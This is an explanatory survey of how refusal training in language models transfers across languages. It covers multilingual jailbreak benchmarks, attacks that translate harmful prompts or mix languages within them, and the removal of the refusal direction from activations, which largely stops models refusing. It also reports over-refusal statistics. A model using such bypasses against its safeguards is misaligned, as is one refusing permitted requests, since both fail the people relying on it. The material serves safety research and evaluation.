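# Cross-lingual transfer of refusal under steering, safety prompts and safety fine-tuning

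## How models are taught to refuse, and what transfer between languages means

Refusal is a chat assistant's declining to help with something harmful, such as making a weapon or defrauding someone. Large language models, the programs behind these assistants, first learn to produce text and then learn to refuse in a separate stage of training, where the examples are mostly in English. Cross-lingual transfer of refusal is the degree to which this behaviour, or a method for strengthening it, carries over from one language to another.

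Refusal training often transfers poorly between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested three models on 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages. The compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse, ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% in English and from 57% to 83% in Yoruba, a West African language. Part of the reason is how developers build the training. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most safety methods are designed for languages with large annotated datasets and a supply of human feedback, which most of the world's languages lack.

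### Refusal training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. After pretraining, the model will continue almost any text and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and the answer the model should give, and training raises the probability of that answer. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. The training set in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) contains 1,800 ordinary instructions, such as a request for a tiramisu recipe, and 200 harmful queries. A smaller share can be enough. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 3% of safety examples, a few hundred, to the fine-tuning data of Meta's LLaMA model. Its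 safety improved substantially and its scores on standard benchmarks held up. With too many such examples, the models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it usually increases when models are trained to refuse more.

Preference training uses both good and bad answers, whereas supervised examples contain only good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older and more elaborate form, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns from their choices to score each answer. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without the scoring network or reinforcement learning.

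One training item for refusal might consist of a prompt $x$ asking how to break into a neighbour's house, a chosen answer $y_w$ that declines, and a rejected answer $y_l$ that gives instructions. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the first step the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal later becomes twice as likely as under the frozen copy and the break-in instructions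 half as likely, the loss with $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.41.

Each update raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, with a weight that grows the more wrong the model's current ranking is. In the example, the weight is 1/2 at the start and 1/3 after the improvement. It would be 2/3 if the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model's output degenerate.

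The formula contains only the probabilities of two particular texts. If both are in English, no term concerns Thai or Yoruba, so any change in those languages happens because the same network handles all of them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Languages with complex word forms or rarely seen scripts tend to break into more fragments, which carry less meaning. Lemofouet and colleagues list this as one of the obstacles to transferring safety behaviour to those languages. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

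Every layer makes two contributions. Its attention component collects information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward component transforms what is there. Neither replaces the vector; both add to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{attention} + \Delta_\ell^{feed\text{-}forward}$$

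Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the components, each of which reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. A refusal in English typically begins with a token such as "Sorry" or "I", so the probabilities for the first token of the answer already show much of the decision to refuse.

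A model's weights are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the values in the residual stream and elsewhere while it processes a particular prompt. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can also change the activations by adding a vector of the right length at some layer. The refusal direction is one such vector, calculated as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers also remove this direction from the activations to see whether refusal disappears, which is called the removal test (many papers say "ablation").

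### Steering, safety prompts and safety fine-tuning

Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. To strengthen refusal, Wang and colleagues add a scaled copy of the refusal direction to the residual stream at a single layer, for every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $r$ is the direction and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the dose. Anyone who wants to do this must be able to overwrite activations in the middle of the computation. A developer can, and so can anybody running a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who reaches a model through a company's interface ordinarily cannot. The direction needs harmful and harmless prompts in its source language (Wang and colleagues used 128 of each) and none in the target language, the one where the effect is wanted.

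A safety prompt is an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The operator of a service places it in the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's first message, and can leave it in English or have it translated. It changes only the input, so it requires no access to the model's internals and no training data. Its effect varies a great deal. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three safety prompts on eight small chat models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. The standard prompt of Meta's LLaMA-2 cut orca-2's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2%, but a shortened version cut an early Mistral model's compliance only from 65% to 55%. LLaMA-2's own chat model refused every harmful question without a safety prompt, and the standard prompt only raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

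Zheng and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless questions already occupied separate regions of the models' activations without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both kinds of question towards refusal without noticeably widening the separation.

A much larger experiment on outputs supports the same conclusion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to split refusal behaviour into two numbers. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones, and let $z$ convert a share into a position on the bell curve. Discriminability, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe requests. The criterion, $c = -\frac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, measures reluctance to refuse anything at all. Across 13 models, replacing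 vague system prompts with explicit ones that included a rule for doubtful cases lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while discriminability barely changed (2.36 against 2.41, a difference that was not statistically significant). The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the three most capable models answered only 28 to 30 requests each and a small model did the labelling, but the criterion shifted in the same direction in 12 of the 13 models. A safety prompt that lowers compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba may therefore also lower compliance with harmless ones, and a study that tests only harmful prompts cannot detect this.

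Safety fine-tuning changes the weights, by the supervised or preference training described above, and so affects every later conversation. It requires access to the weights or to a training service that the model's owner provides. Developers can train on English examples alone and rely on the shared network to carry refusal into other languages. They can also collect examples in each target language, but this costs far more and is limited by the same shortage of data that caused the problem. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which this happened to a safe model fine-tuned on harmless data in a new language.

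### High-resource and low-resource languages

A language is high-resource if it has a lot of digital text and tools for training models, and low-resource if it has little of either. The usual classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes. It counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of raw text. The table gives these classes, with the language counts as reprinted in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022). It places Thai, Yoruba and Tajik according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026).

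| Class | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Tajik, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Yoruba, Zulu |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Thai, Indonesian |
| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
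| 5 | Dominant online, heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The classes are a poor guide to how many people speak a language. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has about 5 million and is in class 3. The measure of raw text is not very good either. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia often misrepresents how much text exists, and proposes counting pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, instead. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) counted the resources on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and datasets, and found that English has far more than even the other six languages in class 5.

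Researchers disagree about which languages count as low-resource. Wang and colleagues group Polish, Thai and Yoruba as mid- and low-resource languages, although they belong to classes 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Ivanova objects that only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. The distinction matters for any claim that a method works "regardless of resource level".

A language's resource class is the same for every model, but whether the language is safety-aligned, meaning that a model reliably refuses harmful prompts in it, also depends on the model. In Thai, Google's gemma2-9B complied with 4.5% of the harmful prompts that Wang and colleagues tried, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21%.

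### What transfers

Papers on this subject use "transfer" for three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In its oldest sense, transfer means that training a model on English examples also changes its behaviour in another language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports such transfer for a related problem, toxic text. After DPO on English pairs alone, the chance that the multilingual model mGPT would produce at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages, with the smallest improvements in Hindi, Korean and Czech. However, recognising and declining a harmful request is a different skill from avoiding insults while continuing a sentence, and the Yoruba figures above suggest that refusal transfers less easily.

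In steering experiments, researchers compute a refusal vector from prompts in a source language, then add or remove it while the model processes a target language. This involves no training, so if the vector changes refusal in the target language, that shows the model represents refusal similarly in both languages. It doesn't show that the model will refuse in the target language without steering.

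For safety prompts, transfer means that an English instruction also governs a conversation in another language. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared English system prompts with prompts in the user's own language, on three models and three benchmarks of general ability. The English prompts gave slightly lower accuracy and consistency, a difference the paper describes as marginal. The benchmarks did not measure refusal, and an instruction to refuse must also work on requests whose harmfulness the model may recognise poorly in the user's language.

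Steering can increase refusal in a language where safety training has had little effect. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B, even after its developer's safety training, complied with 92% of harmful prompts in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction while the model ran reduced this to 43%.

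## How much less often models refuse outside English

Researchers first measured the gap in refusals between English and other languages in 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English prompts and found that GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of them in at least one of four low-resource languages, against under 1% in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MultiJail benchmark, which later studies still use.

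MultiJail has 315 harmful English prompts. Fifteen come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the rest from a collection of test attacks that Anthropic had published. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages, and another group of native speakers checked a random sample. The benchmark classes a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew harmful content, for the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

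| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

The English rate of 0.63% is two prompts out of 315. Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to meet harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, however, much of the difference comes from Bengali, where it gave harmful answers to 28.25% of prompts. The other low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, average about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. Yong and colleagues count Bengali as medium-resource. If MultiJail did the same, ChatGPT's average would be higher for medium-resource languages (15.6%) than for low-resource ones (8.3%),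 reversing the order. GPT-4's average would still be lower for medium-resource languages (6.3%) than for low-resource ones (8.9%).

The rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Before building MultiJail, Deng and colleagues machine-translated the 15 prompts from OpenAI's report, which are deliberately hard to refuse, and tried them on ChatGPT in 30 languages. The attack success rate averaged about 11% in the ten high-resource languages and 55% in the ten low-resource ones, several times the MultiJail figures for the same model. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons between languages on the same prompts are more reliable, and the early studies found the same pattern in them. Shen, Tan and colleagues, in *The Language Barrier*, also found that models gave unsafe answers much more often to malicious prompts in lower-resource languages.

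Plain translation has since lost much of its effect on commercial models. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) sent MultiJail prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili), although every model still had its lowest rate in English. The test used only the 47 prompts whose translations scored best on automatic quality measures, so a single prompt moves a rate by about two points. The differences between languages in harmful answers were not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

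### Small open models in 2025

The gap remained wide in small open-weight models. The table lists the compliance rates Wang and colleagues measured in all 14 languages they tested, sorted by Llama-3.1-8B's rate. The non-English prompts came from Google Translate.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
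| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

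Without Yoruba, the average over the other 12 non-English languages is 9.1% for Llama, 15.0% for Qwen and 3.2% for gemma, 3 to 7 percentage points above each model's English rate. Yoruba is not the only language with a high rate, since Ivanova's rate for Tajik was even higher.

Among the remaining languages, the amount of data poorly predicts how often models comply with harmful prompts. Japanese, Korean and Thai are in classes 5, 4 and 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, yet all three models complied most often in Korean, then Japanese, then Thai. Compliance also varies as much between models as between languages. Gemma complied with a smaller share of harmful prompts in Korean than Qwen did in English, and Qwen's rates in Spanish, Italian and Russian were no higher than its English rate.

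### Larger open models in 2026

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared eight newer models in many more languages, using a set of prompts they call MSafeTemp. They built it from two public English collections. They extended 200 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of direct harmful requests, to 60 languages, and 500 from WildGuardMix, where the request is often hidden in a role-play or some other disguise, to 44. For each language, a model translated the prompts and filled in new harmful phrases, and it made harmless counterparts by filling in innocent ones. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, labelled the answers.

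The table shows attack success rates on the original English prompts and on the translated ones, averaged over languages. It also shows over-refusal on the harmless counterparts.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, over-refusal | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
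| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 29.6% |

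Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave a harmful answer in any language group. An average over 60 languages could hide a failure in one of them, but even if all of Qwen3.5's harmful answers to the translated HarmBench prompts were in one language, its rate there would be only about 24%. Its smaller predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 74% of Wang and colleagues' Yoruba prompts. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and a compliance rate includes harmless answers, but a large improvement is likely.

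Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to none of the English HarmBench prompts and 13.7% of the translated ones. Two of the Swiss Apertus models also did worse after translation, the larger more so than the smaller. Llama-3.3-70B failed most often in English on both HarmBench and WildGuardMix. Gemma-4-31B did worse in translation only on WildGuardMix.

The English and translated columns differ in more than language. The English prompts are the originals, while the translated ones contain newly generated phrases, which may be easier or harder to refuse. Both collections are also public, so a developer may have trained a model on some of the English originals, which would make its English rate look too good. The judge may also introduce error, because it belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and may draw the line between harmful and harmless in the same place.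 When two judges from a different family checked 5,000 answers, the main results pointed the same way.

Some models with the lowest attack success rates also have high over-refusal rates. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts on HarmBench and 45.1% on WildGuardMix. Version 1.5 of the Apertus 8B model cut attack success on translated HarmBench prompts from 10.1% to 1.9% but raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 25.1%. Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5% of harmless prompts on HarmBench but 17.0% on WildGuardMix. When the researchers put the HarmBench requests inside published jailbreak texts, Qwen3.5-27B still gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the harmful requests but refused 31.1% of the harmless ones.

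These over-refusal figures are probably too high. Safety specialists rated a sample of the prompts in 11 languages they spoke. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they rejected a "benign" label, it was often because the softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. A model that refused only these disputed "benign" prompts would have a 35% over-refusal rate without making a mistake by the raters' standard. But Gemma-4-31B refused only 3.2% of the HarmBench counterparts and GPT-OSS-20B refused ten times as many, so GPT-OSS is much stricter whichever labels are right.

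Neuwinger and colleagues also tested localised prompts, which replace a generic phrase with a local group, institution or event. These prompts slightly lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix, but raised it for Apertus-8B. They also exposed different failures. When the rest of the wording was the same, attacks with local and generic phrases succeeded about equally often, but both succeeded on only 40% to 45% of the requests where at least one did.

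Small changes in the filled-in phrase had a similar effect. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing only one version of each prompt misses about half of the prompts that would get past the model in some version. Most tests of refusal in other languages have used one translation per prompt, so they may count a request as safe when the model would answer it if it were worded slightly differently.

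A model with a low score on prompts of English origin may still be unsafe in ways those prompts don't test. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites work in which GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two safest models in the table, recommended toxic local products as safe to people writing in Hausa. Refusing harmful requests would not have prevented this, because asking whether a product is safe is not a harmful request. The reviewers conclude that translated English benchmarks represent local harms like this poorly, and that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

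### Translation errors and answers that miss the point

Most of the low-resource figures rely on machine translation, which works least well in the languages where the gap is largest. A bad translation can raise the rate of harmful answers by obscuring the harmful part of a request so that the model fails to recognise it, or lower the rate by garbling the request so badly that the model cannot produce anything harmful. In Marx and Dunaiski's multi-turn conversations, native speakers who corrected the translations and adapted their messages raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.3 points in isiXhosa and 12.7 in isiZulu. But human testers also raised it by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate.

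Models also give answers that are neither refusals nor help. Yong and colleagues saw GPT-4 repeat phrases, translate the request into English instead of answering it, or take a request for a computer script as one for a theatre script. Their annotators labelled such answers "unclear". The table shows how common these were, and its last column gives the share of prompts that GPT-4 did not refuse (harmful plus unclear answers).

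| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 82.9% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 54.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 95.4% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers most often in Zulu, but it gave answers that were not refusals most often in Hmong. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% would suggest that GPT-4 was safe on 71% of the Hmong prompts, although it refused fewer than 5% of them. Wang and colleagues' Yoruba figures are rates of answers that are not refusals. They show that most Yoruba prompts are not refused, but the share of answers that would help someone do harm must be lower than these figures, perhaps much lower.

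If the only labels are refusal and compliance, a judge has to give one of them to an answer such as "I do not understand". Labelling it a refusal makes a model seem safest in the languages it understands worst, and also makes it seem to refuse many harmless requests in those languages. A third category avoids both errors. MultiJail has one, "invalid", for unrelated or unnatural answers, and Marx and Dunaiski also use one. In their multi-turn tests, they found more irrelevant or nonsensical output in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in the other languages, and suggest that this, rather than stronger safety, explains the lower rates of harmful answers in those two languages.

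Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both translated the models' answers back into English before a judge labelled them, which adds a second translation step. Deng and colleagues argue that labelling safety is fairly easy and doesn't need a high-quality translation. They report that their GPT-4 judge agreed closely with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce.) But the annotators read the same back-translations as GPT-4, so if the translation had distorted an answer, both could have made the same mistake. The agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 can stand in for a human reader of the English text, but not that the English text is faithful. Poor translation probably distorts a short apology less than a list of instructions, so translation errors should affect attack success rates more than refusal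 rates.

### The judge, the filter and the part that was translated

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* how much such choices can change the results, even in languages with plenty of data. They split each harmful request into the words that ask for something and the words that name the harmful act, then wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish within an English sentence, which gave nine versions of each request. Four commercial and open models answered all nine versions of 190 requests, and two judge models, neither made by a developer of the tested models, labelled every answer.

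The main comparison keeps the request and the foreign language the same and changes only which part is in that language. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this changed the refusal rate by 5.3 percentage points in both Spanish and Chinese. On DeepSeek's chat model, it changed the rate by 5.3 points in Spanish and by half a point in the opposite direction in Chinese. None of these four differences remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. A later extension tested two more models. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 points in Spanish, which remained significant after the correction, and by 2.6 points in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version, and its differences were below two points.

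Mistral's refusal rate "in Spanish" therefore depends on which words of the prompt are in Spanish. Benchmarks that translate whole prompts cannot detect this, although people in many places mix languages in ordinary messages. The cause is unclear. The part that names the harmful act is also longer, on average more than twice as long in Chinese, so the amount of foreign text may matter more than its role in the sentence.

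The choice of judge mattered even more than which part was translated. In a pilot on Gemini's answers, one judge labeled 6.4% of them as harmful compliance and a second judge labeled 17.4%. The judges agreed 97.9% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, with a kappa of 0.955, but their kappa for harmful compliance was 0.471. The difference in harmful compliance between versions of a prompt changed little with the judge, from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Comparisons between languages within one study can therefore be sound even when the rates are not, provided the judge is equally strict in each language.

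The judges agreed more on harmful compliance in the main experiment, with a kappa of about 0.88 for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Two people then labelled 185 answers without seeing the judges' labels. The two judges matched the human labels on refusal for 182 and 183 answers, and on harmful compliance for 178 and 177. Their errors on harm were mostly too strict. They labelled six and seven harmless answers as harmful, and each missed one harmful answer. These results support using refusal as the main measure in multilingual tests, as Zhou and colleagues do, and reporting harmful compliance separately. The human labels cover only English, Chinese and Spanish prompts, and judges may do worse in languages like Yoruba.

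Automatic quality checks can also change which harms a study covers. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 requests and kept the 190 for which the language models that marked the two parts agreed and all nine versions passed the checks. Only three of the 20 requests about chemical or biological harm remained, mainly because the model that checked whether a translation preserved the meaning often returned an empty reply. None of the 45 requests about copyright remained. The final rates therefore provide almost no evidence about chemical and biological weapons, where a failure to refuse could do the most damage.

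A limit on answer length had a similar effect. A maximum of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of the answers, more often for some language combinations than for others. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share to 0.8% for Gemini and to zero for DeepSeek.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues tested whether Gemini understood the prompts by separately asking it to restate both parts of each one. It did so correctly for 70.4% of them. Among the requests it understood in both versions being compared, the difference in refusal was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3 in each. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences, although the Spanish result, based on 130 requests, was no longer statistically significant.

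## Whether one refusal direction serves all languages

If a model uses the same internal signal to refuse in every language, developers could strengthen that signal with English data alone and expect some benefit in every language, but if each language has its own signal, each needs its own data. Researchers have studied this by computing the refusal direction in one language and testing whether refusals in another depend on it.

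A single refusal direction serves all the languages in which a model already refuses fairly reliably. In languages where it rarely refuses, its few refusals still depend on the English direction, but a direction computed from such a language's own prompts is weak or erratic. The reason is unsettled.

### Computing the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked in English with 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful instructions through each model, such as a request for phishing scam ideas, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. At every layer they recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction in the chat format, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

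For token position $i$ and layer $l$, the direction is the difference between two averages:

$$r_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|D_{harmful}|}\sum_{t \in D_{harmful}} x_{i,l}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{harmless}|}\sum_{t \in D_{harmless}} x_{i,l}(t)$$

Here $x_{i,l}(t)$ is the residual-stream activation for prompt $t$, and the two sets $D$ contain the harmful and harmless prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to single prompts, and subtracting then removes what both groups share, such as the language and the chat format. The result still contains every average difference between the groups, including topic and style, so a large $r$ does not prove that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

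Each combination of position and layer gives one candidate. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five suitable positions, which makes 160. To choose among them, researchers need a quick measure of refusal that doesn't require generating and reading thousands of answers. They rely on the fact that a model's refusals nearly always open with one of a few tokens. Let $R$ be the set of those tokens and $p_t$ the probability that the answer begins with token $t$. The refusal score is

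$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \; - \; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

The score is zero when the model is equally likely to open with a refusal token or with something else. It is about 2.2 when the probability of a refusal opening is 90%, and about −2.2 when that probability is 10%. Wang and colleagues named it the "refusal score". Arditi's team called the same quantity the "refusal metric" and used "refusal score" for a different check, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the complete answer.

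The chosen candidate is the vector whose removal lowers the score most on 32 further harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues added three conditions. Adding the vector must push the average score on harmless prompts above zero, removing it must hardly change the model's predictions on harmless prompts, and it must not come from the last fifth of the layers, where it might only encode that the next word is "I" rather than anything about harm.

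Removing the direction tests whether it causes refusal or only reflects a difference of topic. All 13 models normally refused nearly every one of 100 harmful test instructions, but largely stopped refusing once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless questions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

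### Directions from German, Chinese and Thai

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse to repeat this in 14 languages. It consists of the English prompts from the earlier study and Google translations of them into 13 other languages. To check the translations, they translated the harmful test prompts back into English and scored how close their meaning was to the originals, where 100 is identical. Yoruba scored 72, and the other languages they list scored between 82 and 91.

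Other languages required new sets of refusal tokens. The researchers sent each model harmful and harmless prompts in each language and kept the opening tokens that were frequent and distinctive in its responses to the harmful ones. Most were forms of "I", such as "Ich" in German. For Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, the only token kept was the English "I", which may mean that the model often refused Yoruba requests in English.

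The researchers also dropped every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score before drawing the 128 for each language. This keeps the harmful average close to what they wanted to measure, but it limits the conclusion, because the directions reflect only prompts that the model already leans towards refusing in that language. The filter removes few candidates for English, where the models refuse almost every harmful prompt, but most of them for Yoruba.

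In the first experiment, the researchers removed the English direction from models of four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2) and measured compliance with the harmful test prompts in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every safety-aligned language and every model, including gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had been among the most reliable at refusing across languages. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba rose from 57% to 87%.

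In the second experiment, removing a direction computed only from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to close to 90% or above in all the safety-aligned languages, in each of three models. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The exception was Yoruba, whose directions had little effect on most other languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They transferred somewhat better in gemma-2-9B, the only one of the three models that refused a large share of Yoruba prompts.

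Wang and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages. Their results suggest that strong safety alignment may not be necessary. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions from all three source languages transferred even though compliance rates in those languages were above 10%, which they marked as a sign of weak safety.

### Parallel directions

The explanation they offer is geometrical. The standard measure of whether two vectors $a$ and $b$ point the same way is their cosine similarity:

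$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of length. If the English refusal direction were $(2, 0)$ and the Thai one $(1, 0.1)$, their cosine similarity would be 0.995, although the Thai vector is about half as long. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors chosen at random almost always have a cosine similarity near zero.

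Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction chosen for each source language with the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts in every other language, at every layer and token position. Similarity was consistently high near where the source direction was strongest, which was around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 19 to 23 in gemma-2-9B. They therefore describe the directions as approximately parallel across languages.

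The directions could be parallel only because the prompts cover the same topics in every language. The prompts in all 14 languages are translations of the same English pool, in which the harmful requests concern crime and abuse and the harmless ones concern everyday tasks. If a model represents topics the same way across languages, the difference vectors would be parallel even if refusal worked separately in each language. Topic alone is unlikely to explain the result, because deleting a pure topic vector should not have changed refusals as much as deleting these directions did in the removal tests.

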